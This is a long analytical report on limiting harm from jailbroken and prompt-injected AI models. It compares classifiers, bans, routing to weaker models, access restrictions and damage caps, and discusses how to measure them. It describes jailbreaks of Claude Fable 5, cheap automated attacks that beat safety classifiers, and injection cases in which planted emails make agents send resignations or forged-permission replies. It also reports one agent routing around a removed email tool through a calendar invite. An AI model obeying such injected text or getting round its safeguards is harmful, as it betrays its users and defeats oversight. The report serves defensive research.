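The earlier test for damage limits assumed that the attacker writes every output of the model. That assumption doesn't work for dangerous knowledge, because someone who could write the answer wouldn't need the model. The nearest equivalent is to assume that the model answers every question as well as it can and that any filter judging the text lets it through. A control then limits damage if the user can do less harm with the control in place than without it.

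How much harm an answer adds also depends on what the user could have learned elsewhere. Let U(M) be the most harm a user could do with the full help of model M, and U₀ the most they could do with everything else available, such as textbooks, search engines and other models. The blast radius of a jailbreak is then

D = U(M) − U₀

This difference mattered in a dispute over Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released to the public on June 9, 2026. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes how researchers at Amazon got past the model's safeguards. The model identified several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, wrote code showing how to exploit one. On June 12 the US government ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using the model. Anthropic couldn't check nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone until July 1.

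Anthropic then gave the exploit task to eight other models, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, and all eight could produce the same code. On that evidence, the jailbreak succeeded but D was close to zero. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this conclusion, though, and the comparison doesn't cover what a better jailbreak might get Fable 5 to produce.

Anthropic is now working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to draft a scale for the severity of jailbreaks. It has four scores: how far the jailbreak takes a user beyond existing tools, how many harmful tasks it works for, how little effort it takes to turn into an attack, and how easily other people can find it. The first two are rough estimates of D, and the other two concern how likely the harm is and how soon it might come.

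### Classifiers on requests and answers

Training a model to refuse was the first defense against jailbreaks, and adaptive attackers beat it. *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks* reported a 100% success rate against many models, including GPT-4o and the Claude models of the time. Companies have since added classifiers, separate models that screen for harmful requests and answers.

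Anthropic introduced its version in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025). The developers write a "constitution", a set of rules defining harmful and allowed content, and use it to generate artificial training examples. To cover a new threat, they can change the rules and generate more examples. One classifier checks the user's request, and another checks the answer as the model writes it and can stop it partway through.

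An early prototype withstood thousands of hours of attempts to break it, but Anthropic found that it refused too many harmless requests and needed too much computing power. The next version added 23.7% to the computing power required and 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate on harmless requests. Anthropic reports that a public contest to break the system produced one universal jailbreak, a single strategy that works on most of the forbidden questions in a field.

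Separate classifiers for the request and the answer can miss harm that is visible only when the two are read together. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) replaced the two classifiers with an "exchange classifier" that evaluates the answer in light of the request. This made the system harder to beat but used 50% more compute, so they looked for a way to screen ordinary traffic with less.

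Their solution uses the activations, the numbers that the main model computes anyway as it writes each token. A probe turns these into an estimate of how likely the exchange is to be harmful:

probability of harm = σ(w · a + b)

Here a is the list of activations, w and b are values learned in training, and σ is the logistic function. The calculation takes almost no computation compared with running a second model. The probe's scores are averaged over neighboring tokens, so one odd word doesn't stop an answer. When the score is high enough, the software passes the exchange to a full classifier and decides whether to block it from a weighted sum of the probe's score (55%) and the classifier's (45%). The probe can flag exchanges liberally because a flag only sends them to the classifier. In a month of real traffic, the probe passed on about 5.5% of exchanges, and the whole system would have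 blocked 0.05%.

The table compares the four designs that Cunningham and colleagues tested. Paid attackers tried to get answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A "serious flaw" is an attack that worked on more than five of the questions, with answers at least half as detailed as those of an unprotected model.

| Design | Added computing cost, relative to the older design | Attack queries | Serious flaws | Flaws per million queries | Real traffic refused |
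|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older design, separate classifiers | 100% | 695,000 | 13 | 19 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 226,000 | 2 | 9 | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 27.8% | 569,000 | 5 | 9 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5% | 198,000 | 1 | 5 | 0.050% |

The savings in compute are large and clear, but the gain in security is less certain. At the older design's rate, 198,000 queries would have turned up 3.7 serious flaws on average, with a 12% chance of finding one or none. The drop in refusals is also smaller than a comparison of 0.05% with the 0.38% from 2025 suggests, because the older design, as rebuilt for this study, refused only 0.073%.

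Attackers spent about 1,736 hours on the final design. The one serious flaw took 30 hours to find, and nobody found a jailbreak that worked on all eight questions. Nobody in the contest found such a jailbreak for the third design either, but Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that experts outside the contest did, with substantial effort and automated tools.

### What other testers found

In its December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the UK government's AI Security Institute reported finding universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested, but the effort needed had risen sharply in some cases. Its experts took 10 minutes to get one leading model to answer questions about biological misuse, using a known weakness. They took more than seven hours with another leading model released six months later, because they had to invent a jailbreak. The institute expects that a novice would need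 far longer.

That progress was uneven. Some recent models still fell to basic, widely available jailbreaks, and a model with strong protection against biological misuse might have little protection against other kinds of misuse. More capable models weren't reliably harder to break. In data from one public attack contest, capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in robustness. The institute attributes the differences mostly to how much work each company puts into its safeguards.

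Hours of expert effort are a poor guide to a defense's strength once attackers automate the work. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (2026) presented an automated attack that beat both Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers and the classifier that screens requests to OpenAI's GPT-5. The attack typically took 660,000 queries and cost $330 against Anthropic's classifiers, and took 800,000 queries and cost $210 against OpenAI's. Human attackers made fewer than a third as many queries against the final design of Cunningham and colleagues, so their failure to find a universal jailbreak is weak evidence of how that design would hold up against an attacker with this tool.

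Classifiers might still cap the harm if getting past them always made the model less useful. Cunningham and colleagues saw signs of this with two attacks on the older design. On a difficult science test, Claude Opus 4 scored 74.2% normally but 49% and 32.3% under the conditions those attacks imposed, so an attacker would have had the help of a much weaker model. The researchers correctly warned that other attacks might weaken the model less. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026), the automated attack got 92% to 100% of a set of harmful biology requests past Anthropic's classifier on three Claude models, while reducing the models' capabilities by less than 5%. Classifiers therefore lower the chance of success, P(S), without reliably lowering D.

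### Bans and patches

The automated attack is cheap, but it is easy to notice because many of its queries set off the classifiers before one gets through. The attack is difficult to stop by judging each exchange alone, so the UK AI Security Institute recommends that companies look for suspicious patterns across many exchanges.

A company can make the attack harder by banning accounts that raise too many of those alarms. Suppose a tenth of the 660,000 queries raise an alarm and the company closes an account after 100 alarms. The attacker would then need 660 accounts, and opening them may be much harder than finding $330. These numbers are invented. A company that closed accounts this readily would also need a way to handle honest users who trip the classifier by mistake.

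A ban that interrupts an attack before it works lowers P(S). After a successful jailbreak, a ban can limit the damage only if the attacker needs more answers. Someone working on a weapon for months may need many more, and would lose the model's help with later problems. But a ban can't take back an answer the model has already given, or stop an attacker who can open another account.

Fast patching has a similar limit. After the Amazon report, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but raised more false alarms during routine coding. That figure covers one known technique, so it has the same weakness as any static test. A patch does reduce the total harm from a jailbreak that is spreading online, since fewer people can use it before it stops working. For the most severe cases, Anthropic plans to start deploying preliminary fixes as soon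 as it confirms the jailbreak's severity, and it is setting up a team to watch for reports around the clock. None of this is possible for a model whose parameters anyone can download, because the developer no longer controls the copies.

### Sending risky requests to a weaker model

When Fable 5's classifiers detect a risky request, the software sends it to a less capable Claude model, originally Opus 4.8, and tells the user. This lowers P(S) but does not change D. Anyone who triggers the classifier gets only the weaker model's help, but the test assumes that the attacker has fooled the classifier, in which case Fable 5 answers with its full capability.

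Its main advantage is that false alarms disrupt users less. A user whose harmless question triggers the classifier still gets a decent answer, so Anthropic can make the classifier much more cautious. Anthropic deliberately blocks requests that are probably harmless, which it calls a safety margin, and it made this margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. A minor jailbreak may then release only material from the margin. Anthropic places every Fable 5 jailbreak reported by the end of June in this category.

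The margin was widest in biology. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that Fable 5 launched with almost all biology questions blocked, including ordinary ones about symptoms and lab results. In August the company rewrote the classifier's constitution and retrained the classifier, which cut the number of biology requests sent to the weaker model by about 85%. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker model, by then Opus 5, so Fable 5 remained unusable for professional drug development. This loss of utility is much larger than the 0.05% refusal rate suggests, and it falls almost entirely on one group of users.

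Better classifiers may not remove this drawback, because the same knowledge often serves both legitimate and harmful purposes. Scientists making a live vaccine have to grow the pathogen that the vaccine protects against. The drug captopril, which treats high blood pressure, came from research on a toxic part of snake venom. An attacker can describe a weapons project as this kind of research, and the text of the request may not show the difference.

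### Removing knowledge or access

Developers can also remove dangerous material from the training data, so that the model never learns it. This passes the test, because a model can't explain what it hasn't learned, even if it answers every question as well as it can. It is also the only control discussed here that could still work after the developer releases the model's parameters, because anyone can then cheaply undo the refusal training and switch off the classifiers.

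The evidence for filtering training data is still thin. The UK AI Security Institute saw early signs that removing certain sources keeps a model from learning harmful skills while preserving harmless ones, but considered it unclear how precise or effective the technique can be. A capable model might work out the missing facts from related ones, or an attacker might supply the missing documents in the prompt. Because the model never acquires the filtered knowledge, a company also can't make an exception for a trusted user such as a vaccine laboratory, as it could by switching off a classifier.

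Restricting access avoids that problem. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organizations, which used it to find and fix flaws in their software. Nobody else could get an answer from the model, however they worded a request, so the restriction limited the harm they could do to what they could do without it. It doesn't stop a dishonest employee at one of those organizations or a thief with an employee's password, but there are far fewer people to watch.

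The release of Fable 5 in June loosened this cap. Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to vetted partners. Fable 5 gave the public access to the model with classifiers in place. An outsider who beat the classifiers could now use most of the model's capabilities, when previously outsiders could use none, so safety came to depend on how hard the classifiers were to beat.

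Such a restriction also loses its value over time. In late 2025, the UK AI Security Institute estimated that the best freely downloadable models were four to eight months behind the best closed ones. As other models catch up, U₀ rises and D shrinks, but only because attackers can do the same harm without the restricted model. The institute calls the time gained an "adaptation buffer", during which defenders can repair software or otherwise prepare. Access restrictions therefore postpone much of the harm, and how much they prevent depends on what defenders do in the meantime.

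### The pause on new releases

In November 2026 Anthropic again withheld access, pausing the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) quotes the essay in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced the pause and wrote that the classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require".

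*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* also announced a separate delay to the training of Anthropic's next model. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that this delay will last at least six weeks and that no specific incident prompted it. The pause on releases has no fixed length because it depends on the classifiers.

A standard that rises with capability follows from the arithmetic of risk. If T is the largest expected harm that a company will accept from a model, it can release the model only if P(S) × D ≤ T, which means

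P(S) ≤ T / D

Classifiers that were good enough for one model can therefore be inadequate for a more dangerous one, even if nobody has found a new way to beat them. Anthropic hasn't published a value for T, and nobody can measure D precisely for a weapon that no one has built, so in practice the decision rests on judgment.

The pause caps the harm that the public can do with the unreleased models, but not the harm that employees might do with them or that the models might do by themselves. For one frontier model, Anthropic also restricted internal use while it strengthened its monitoring. The pause blocks much more legitimate work than a classifier that refuses one request in 2,000, because the public can't use the models at all.

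## How to measure each kind of defense

A company can apply the rule P(S) ≤ T / D only if it can estimate both P(S), the chance that an attack succeeds, and D, the damage a successful attack could do. Testers estimate P(S) by attacking the system as hard as they can and counting how often they get through. They estimate D by assuming that an attack has succeeded and finding out how much harm the attacker can still do.

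### Measuring how often attacks succeed

An attack success rate depends on the attacker as much as on the defense, so evaluators need to describe the attacker. Nasr and colleagues recommend telling human testers about every defense in the system. They also advise researchers to try breaking their own defenses by hand, because a defense's designer is often best placed to find its weaknesses. Finally, they recommend releasing code that makes it easy for outsiders to try too.

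Evaluators should also report the success rate at several numbers of attempts. Deep and colleagues needed 277 rounds to break a chatbot with security rules at both ends of its prompt. In a 25-round test, only one attack in 250 leaked anything, a phrase from the instructions. They warn that tests shorter than 50 to 100 rounds can make a defense look much stronger than it is, but even a 100-round test would have missed this failure. Evaluators should also report the average cost of a success, including failed searches.

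Code can check whether an attack made a payment go through, but researchers often use a language model to judge whether an attack produced harmful text. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, describe several ways these judgments can go wrong. Many judges count any answer that isn't a refusal as a successful attack, even if the answer is harmless. An attack can also fool the judge along with the defended model, so the judge scores a successful attack as a failure. And if a defense filters its output with the same model that later judges that output, the defense gets a perfect score by definition. Nasr and colleagues checked their successful attacks by hand to make sure none merely exploited the scoring.

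Rando and colleagues also point out that a model that refuses every request looks perfectly safe, so an attack success rate should be reported with a measure of utility. *RAISED* (Dhouib, Elliker and colleagues, 2026) measures utility both with and without an attack. Its defense trains a model to respond to text containing an injection as the original model would respond to the same text without it. The table shows results on AgentDojo's fixed attacks with Gemma 4 12B, a small open-weight model. SecAlign++ is the training method behind MetaSecAlign.

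| Defense | Attack success | Utility, no attack | Utility, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.5% | 84.5% | 64.0% |
| PromptGuard 2 | 16.1% | 84.5% | 42.9% |
| SecAlign++ | 1.1% | 77.3% | 74.8% |
| RAISED | 1.0% | 83.5% | 80.5% |

PromptGuard 2, a detector, more than halved attack success and did not reduce the number of tasks the agent completed when there was no attack. But under attack, the agent completed a third fewer tasks with the detector than without it, so an attacker who only wanted to disrupt the user's work would do better against the defended agent.

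Training can also lower attack success while weakening abilities that a security benchmark doesn't test. When Dhouib and colleagues doubled the amount of SecAlign++ training for another model, Nemotron, attack success on AgentDojo fell from 4.0% to 0.7%, but the model's score on a programming test fell from 64.6% to 13.4%.

A utility test should include some legitimate tasks that require the agent to act on instructions it finds in outside material. In one of Dhouib and colleagues' examples, a user asked for a password change that required a verification code. The undefended model retrieved the code with its tools and finished the job. A model trained to resist injections stopped and asked the user for the code, although the user had told it to complete the task alone. For defenses that check an agent's actions, Narisetty and colleagues propose also counting requests for approval and measuring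 the extra computation. In their test, Progent needed about 15 times as many language model calls per task.

### What a test with no successes can prove

Dhouib and colleagues also tried to attack their models adaptively with PISmith, which rewards its attacking model for successful injections. For most combinations of model and defense, the reward stayed at zero throughout, so the attacking model had nothing to learn from. They wrote that "a failed optimization run is not evidence of adaptive robustness" and claimed only that their defense resists fixed attacks, rather than reporting an adaptive success rate of 0%.

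That was the right decision, because the runs failed for a reason another attacker could avoid. In Google DeepMind's swarm study, for example, the attackers received partial credit for near misses, so they could improve before their first success.

Evaluators can check whether an attack success rate of zero is due to the defense. No attack worked on AgentDojo's office tasks, even without Progent, so Narisetty and colleagues examined the agent's actions in one case. They confirmed that it had received the injection but ignored it while answering the user's question. They also found that the agent could carry out three of the six attacker goals when asked directly. The result was therefore genuine, but it gave no information about Progent.

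Even a strong attack that never succeeds leaves some uncertainty. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, all N fail with probability (1 − p)^N. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^N = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/N) ≈ 3 / N

The approximation, which statisticians call the rule of three, works because −ln(0.05) is almost exactly 3. After 100 attempts with no success, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%. After 15,000, it could be as high as 0.02%.

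An attacker who can retry may be able to exploit even a rate that small. To be 95% confident that an attacker with n attempts has at most a 1% chance of success, testers need to show that p, the success rate per attempt, is below about 0.01 / n. By the rule of three, that takes about 300 × n test attempts without a success, or 30,000 if the attacker gets 100 tries.

The rule also assumes independent attempts, which an adaptive test doesn't provide. Deep and colleagues counted 15,000 failed attacks against their code filter, but these came from only six runs, and within each run the attacker built on its earlier attempts. If a run starts with unpromising ideas, thousands of its attacks may fail together. Treating each run as a single trial gives zero successes in six, which puts the exact upper bound on the chance that another run of the same kind would find a leak at 39%.

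The bound also doesn't cover attacks of a kind that nobody tried. In Nasr and colleagues' test, GPT-5 Mini resisted every standard injection, but their search attack succeeded 75% of the time. Testing a million more copies of the standard injection would have pushed the upper bound close to zero without revealing this weakness. Nasr and colleagues conclude that testing can't prove a defense robust and can only show that the testers' best attempts to break it failed.

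### Testing a damage limit

Testers of a damage limit can avoid much of this difficulty, because they don't have to find the words that would fool the model. *AgentCrypt* (2025) and *Sapien* (2026), which propose safeguards for agents, start from the same assumption as the definition of a damage limit, that the attacker controls the model's output. A test built on this assumption could go as follows:

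1. List every action that the agent's tools, credentials and network connections allow, including actions it never takes in normal use.
2. Replace the model with a script that attempts these actions, alone, repeatedly and in combination.
3. Attack the boundary itself, for example with links that lead out of an approved folder or with files that the software might process before it asks for permission.
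4. Record the largest loss of each kind, how long it takes someone to notice, how long it takes to cut off the agent's access, and what the owner can undo.
5. Look for harm that the agent can do without breaking any rule.

The record should include how long detection and revocation take, because under a limit on the rate of harm, such as messages per hour, the total harm can grow until someone cuts off the agent.

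The table shows invented figures that testers might record for the small business's email assistant. The assistant can spend up to $2,000 a month and send up to 20 messages an hour, only to known contacts. The owner checks the bank statement monthly.

| What the script does | Time to detect and revoke | Largest loss | Can the owner undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pays a stranger | 31 days | $4,000 | Only if the bank recovers the money |
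| Sends false messages to customers | 8 hours, then 1 hour | 180 messages | No |
| Deletes the inbox | 1 day | All messages | Yes, from a backup the assistant can't reach |
| Overpays a real supplier | 31 days | $4,000 | Probably, if the supplier is honest |

The loss from payments is twice the monthly cap because an attacker who starts on the last day of a month can spend two months' allowances before the owner sees a statement. Overpaying a supplier is a form of task tampering. A script can do this only if a tester has thought of it, so the fifth step depends on imagination, just as attacking a model does.

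*Parallax* (Fokou, 2026) gives a practical reason for removing the model from the test. Its system runs an agent in one process and checks the agent's proposed actions in another. Fokou first sent attacks through three language models, and no attack succeeded in any configuration, even with the checks switched off. The models refused every harmful request, so the 0% success rate didn't show whether the checks worked. Fokou then skipped the model and fed 280 harmful tool calls directly into the checks. The default settings blocked 277 of these calls and none of 50 legitimate ones. Stricter settings blocked all 280 but also 18 of the 50 legitimate calls.

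The worst-case loss depends on the three calls that got through, so a block rate of 98.9% doesn't measure blast radius. One was a command that lists a computer's environment variables, where programmers often store passwords and access keys. If those keys opened the company's main database, that one call could do more harm than most of the 277 blocked calls would have.

Many of the blocks also came from components that an attacker might fool. Fokou reports that fixed policy rules stopped 43 of the calls, pattern matching combined with a trained classifier stopped 163, a language model stopped 73, and a simulated human stopped one. The test used a fixed set of calls, so nobody tried rewording a call until the classifier or the language model accepted it. Fokou also added rules after early tests revealed gaps, and the final figures may partly reflect this tuning. The defense blocked none of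 50 legitimate calls, but by the rule of three, its false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 6%.

Testers should attack the undo function as well. Parallax saves a copy of a file before the agent overwrites or deletes it, and by default keeps 100 copies for up to 30 days. A script could destroy an important file, make 100 trivial changes, and then check whether those changes pushed out the saved copy.

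### Published measures of blast radius and severity

Some researchers have tried to express the blast radius as a single number. Luo, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, developed a method that works out which tools a type of task needs and withholds the rest. To measure the benefit, they drew a graph with an arrow from one tool to another whenever the output of the first could serve as input to the second. They also marked some tools as high-risk, such as those that send data out or do something irreversible. The blast radius is then

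(high-risk tools the attacker can reach) / (all high-risk tools)

for an attacker who starts from the most advantageous tool. Averaged over three benchmarks, this fell from 100% when agents had every tool to 15.9% with PRISM, and the agents completed 78.2% of their tasks.

This score counts tools without considering how much loss each could cause. If a developer removes ten minor tools but leaves the one that makes payments, the score improves even though an attacker can still empty the account. A $2,000 cap on payments would limit the loss but leave the score unchanged. The graph may also make an agent look safer than it is, because an attacker who steers the model can call any tool the agent has, whether or not an arrow leads to it. *SoK* (2025), a survey of authorization in agents, describes similar methods that count the resources an agent's permissions let it reach. These counts also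 fail to reflect that losses differ in size.

*A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (Parisel, 2026) proposes a measure of how far apart two actions are in a company's structure. It is meant for companies that run many agents, where one agent may be able to write to a file that another reads. Two resources with nothing in common but the company itself score 0.5, two in the same division score 0.125, and each further level they share divides the score by four. Sensitive resources can have up to twice the normal score. A high score for two agents that can influence each other is a reason to review their combined permissions. Parisel states that the score doesn't measure severity. For example, reading a database and deleting it are zero distance apart because both actions concern the same resource.

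Other measures grade what an agent did. *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (Owiredu-Ashley, 2026) uses a scale from L0, for no harm, to L6, for a chain of increasingly harmful actions. An irreversible action that affects only the user is L3, one that reaches an outsider is L4, and one that gives somebody lasting access is L5.

The scale caught a failure that AgentDojo's own scoring missed. With GPT-4o mini as the agent, a filter that removed dangerous tools cut the measured attack success rate from 40% to 0%. But in one of the 55 runs, the agent, unable to send email, invited the attacker's address to a calendar event instead. AgentDojo checked only for an email to the attacker, while Owiredu-Ashley's program checked for the attacker's address in any consequential tool call and rated the run L4.

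In another test, Spotlighting lowered the success rate from 48% to 40%, but the number of runs at L5 or L6 rose from one to three out of 50. That increase could easily be chance, so it isn't good evidence that Spotlighting makes the remaining attacks worse, but it illustrates how harm could rise while the success rate falls.

The levels rank harms but don't measure their size. A payment of $5 to a stranger and one of $500,000 would both be L4. The order is also debatable. Giving an attacker access to a file is L5 and emailing them the same file is L4, although the attacker gets the contents either way. Automated grading can also be inaccurate. Three leading language models mostly agreed with Owiredu-Ashley's program, but all three rated every L6 chain as L4.

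Weights can represent the size of the damage, but someone has to choose them. *From Attack Success to Attack Severity* (2026), which studies attacks on agents' memories, includes a scoring scheme that gives double weight to actions that involve money or outside tools or are irreversible. It also tests its results under 1,000 other sets of weights, each within a factor of two of the originals. This is a good way to check whether a conclusion depends on arbitrary choices, but actual losses vary by much more than a factor of two. Emptying the business owner's $20,000 account costs more than 100 times as much as inflating a refund by $175.

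*LLM in the Middle* (2025) rates threats to language-model systems on two standard computer-security scales, the OWASP Risk Rating and CVSS. The ratings come from written scenarios that assume the system is vulnerable. They can help a company decide which threats to examine first, but they don't measure what the company could lose.

An insurer needs a dollar amount. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) proposes linking each task an agent performs to the assets the task exposes and the loss a customer could claim under a contract. The insurer can then set a premium, but this method leaves out any harm the contract doesn't cover.

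*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) argues against combining different harms into one number. There is no defensible rate for converting a leaked customer record into dollars or a breach of regulations, so any fixed rate hides a value judgment. Evaluators can instead report financial losses in dollars, exposed records as a count and irreversible actions as a list, and let the people who would bear the losses decide how to weigh them.

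### Two assistants with opposite strengths

When money is the only thing at stake, we can compare defenses without converting different kinds of harm into a common unit. In an invented example, each attack on assistant A has a 0.1% chance of compromising it, and a compromise costs the user $1,000,000. Each attack on assistant B has a 10% chance, but a cap enforced outside the model limits the user's total loss to $500. Assume that attacks are independent, and that the first compromise costs the user the full amount and later ones cost nothing.

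| | Assistant A | Assistant B |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss, 1 attempt | $1,000 | $50 |
| Expected loss, 100 attempts | about $95,200 | about $500 |
| Worst case for one user | $1,000,000 | $500 |
| Expected loss, 10,000 users with 1 attempt each | $10 million | $500,000 |
| Worst case, 10,000 users | $10 billion | $5 million |

A is 100 times safer than B by attack success rate, but its expected loss is 20 times higher after one attempt and about 190 times higher after 100. By then an attacker has almost certainly taken B's $500 and can get nothing more, while each further attempt on A still adds hundreds of dollars to its expected loss.

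A would match B's expected loss from a single attempt only if its chance of compromise fell to 0.005%. By the rule of three, testers would need 60,000 independent attempts without a success to demonstrate this. Demonstrating that A matches B against an attacker with 100 attempts would take about 600,000, and the result would still apply only to the kinds of attacks that the testers used.

B's advantage depends on the cap working. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a flaw in the payment code lets an attacker take $1,000,000 from B as well. B's expected loss from one attempt then rises from $50 to about $1,050, slightly more than A's. With 100 attempts it is about $10,500, still far below A's. A small chance that the cap fails can therefore matter more than a large change in B's success rate, so testers of B should spend most of their time on the payment code.

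The last two rows of the table describe an attacker who plants one text that 10,000 users' assistants read. B's cap applies to each user separately, so the total loss can reach 10,000 × $500 = $5 million. That total would matter to a company that has promised to reimburse its customers, though it may not matter to a single user.

The company's chance of facing the worst case depends on whether the assistants fail together. If their outcomes are independent, about 1,000 of the B assistants will obey the text, and the total loss will usually be between $470,000 and $530,000. If they all respond in the same way, there is a 90% chance of no loss and a 10% chance of a $5 million loss. The expected loss is $500,000 in both cases, so reporting only the average would hide the difference.

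A limit across users makes the full $5 million harder to collect. If the company blocks payments to any bank account that has received a total of $20,000 from customers' assistants, the attacker needs 250 accounts to collect it all.

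## Dividing effort between the two

A company that has estimated P(S) and D still has to decide which one to spend the next month reducing. Most organizations that publish advice about agents recommend working on both, but they disagree about which matters more.

### What companies and agencies advise

OpenAI puts much of its effort into the model. *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes how the company protects Atlas, a web browser whose agent can click and type for the user. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train a language model to write prompt injections. This attacker can test an injection in a simulator and read the agent's full reasoning, which outsiders never see, before settling on a final version. OpenAI then trains the agent to resist the attacks that work. In one successful attack, the user asked for an out-of-office reply,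 and a planted email made the agent send the user's resignation to the chief executive instead.

OpenAI considers prompt injection, like online scams, "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", and aims to make attacks steadily harder to carry out. The post gives no success rates from before and after the training, so it's hard to tell how much harder they have become. OpenAI's *Designing agents to resist prompt injection*, from March 2026, says that real attacks increasingly resemble the manipulation of people, so developers also need to limit the damage from attacks that succeed.

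David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre first considers the damage an attack could do. He compares a language model to a "confused deputy", a program that someone with fewer privileges tricks into misusing its own. Programmers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but he calls language models "inherently confusable". He therefore raises the option of not using a language model at all if the system can't tolerate the remaining risk. Most of the other advice leaves this option out.

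OWASP (2026), a nonprofit foundation that ranks software security risks, published its latest list for language-model applications in August. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, OWASP advises developers to assume that attackers will eventually get past the model, and to restrict what the model may do and where its output may go. Prompt injection ranked first for the third year in a row. "Excessive agency", which covers unnecessary tools, permissions and autonomy, rose from sixth to third.

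According to the security company ReversingLabs, a vote of practitioners determined three-quarters of the ranking, and data from 6,639 incidents determined the rest. Prompt injection would not have made the top ten on incident data alone. OWASP says this is because teams work hard to stop injections, so few successful ones reach public databases. If so, existing defenses work better against real attackers than laboratory tests suggest. But the count could also be low because few criminals have tried yet, or because victims don't notice.

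One critic of the list, Larry Maccherone of Lumenize, told ReversingLabs that restricting agents makes them worse at finding and repairing their own security holes. He also argued that nobody can approve an agent's behavior in advance when it chooses its actions as it runs, and that developers should concentrate on detecting failures quickly. Quick detection lowers D, but it comes too late once a password has been stolen. A spending cap works even when nobody can predict what the agent will do.

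Google combines the two approaches. *Google's Approach for Secure AI Agents* (Díaz, Kern and Olive, 2025) argues that restrictions in ordinary software can't account for context and may block useful work, while a model's judgment can still be manipulated. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes the resulting design for Google's browser. For each task, a gatekeeper that never sees web content decides which sites the agent may only read and which it may also act on, although the first version tracked only the sites that the agent may both read and act on. Ordinary code also checks the web addresses that the model writes and allows only known public ones, because an address can carry stolen data.

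Chrome also has a second model, the "critic", which vetoes actions that don't serve the user's goal. It receives only a description of each proposed action, so text on a web page can't reach it directly. The critic lowers P(S), as does the model that approves commands in Claude Code, while the restrictions on sites and addresses lower D.

### Requests that no model can judge from the text

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, argue that training can't solve the whole problem. Suppose an email asks an assistant to process a travel refund and states that the department head has approved it. If that is true, the assistant should act. If it's false, the email is an attack. An assistant that can't check sees the same text either way, so it must act with the same probability q in both cases:

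P(act | attack) + P(refuse | honest request) = q + (1 − q) = 1

At least one of these error rates is therefore 50% or more, however well the developer has trained the model.

The paper's title is stronger than its theorem, which applies only when the two cases look identical. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian acknowledge they haven't proved that such cases exist in every deployment. With a trusted record of approvals, for example, the assistant could determine which refund request was honest. They expect ambiguous cases to become more common as agents work with less supervision, because each way of checking covers only some of the claims an attacker can invent.

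In their main experiment, users asked an email assistant running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 only to read or summarize mail, and an attacker tried to make it send a reply. Fixed emails that falsely claimed permission worked 0.67% of the time. Given three series of up to 15 tries, a language model that revised its emails succeeded in 96.7% of 150 scenarios. Its most common trick was to forge an earlier message in which the user gave permission. Ordinary software could often catch this by checking whether the user had sent it, so the result doesn't show that these attacks are unstoppable. The assistant's instructions also told it to act without asking the user first, which probably made it easier to fool.

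Training against injections made a similar problem worse. When the user had asked only for a summary, Llama 3.3 70B replied to 54.0% of emails that claimed permission, while MetaSecAlign, the version trained to resist injections, replied to 88.2%. That training evidently didn't teach the model to distinguish who could authorize an action.

OpenAI's case for training predates this argument but still holds up against it. Training can help wherever honest and malicious requests look different. A request for an out-of-office reply never authorizes a resignation, so a better model can resist that attack without refusing anything legitimate. SecPO's results suggest that such gains can be large. But a supplier's email announcing a new bank account may be honest, because suppliers do change banks. If nothing else in the email shows whether it is fraudulent, the assistant has to check a record or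 ask someone.

If it can do neither, the best choice depends on the stakes. Let f be the share of such emails that are attacks, D the loss from acting on an attack, and u the cost of refusing an honest request. Acting is better on average only if

f × D < (1 − f) × u

If 1% of the emails are attacks and each needless refusal costs the owner $20 in time, the assistant should act only when less than $1,980 is at stake. It should refuse if the whole $20,000 balance is exposed, but it could go ahead if payments to new accounts are capped at $500. A damage limit can therefore make an agent more useful, at least until attackers learn about the policy and the fraction of emails that are attacks, f, rises.

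### How each kind of defense affects the other

The ceiling on expected loss is P(S) × D, so halving either factor halves the ceiling, but the two halvings differ in how much effort they take and how easily the company can confirm them. Lowering the email assistant's cap from $2,000 to $1,000 takes a moment, and testing the payment code shows whether it works, though the owner then has to pay more bills personally. Confirming that retraining has cut a success rate from 2% to 1% is much harder. Testers need about 2,300 independent attacks on each version to have an 80% chance of detecting that change at the usual significance level.

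Retries can also cancel most of the benefit of a lower success rate. If an attacker makes 100 independent attempts, cutting the success rate per attempt from 10% to 5% lowers the chance of a compromise only from nearly 100% to 99.4%. Cutting it from 0.1% to 0.05% lowers that chance from 9.5% to 4.9%. Lowering the success rate therefore helps most when the expected number of successes, which is the number of attempts times the success rate, is already well below 1.

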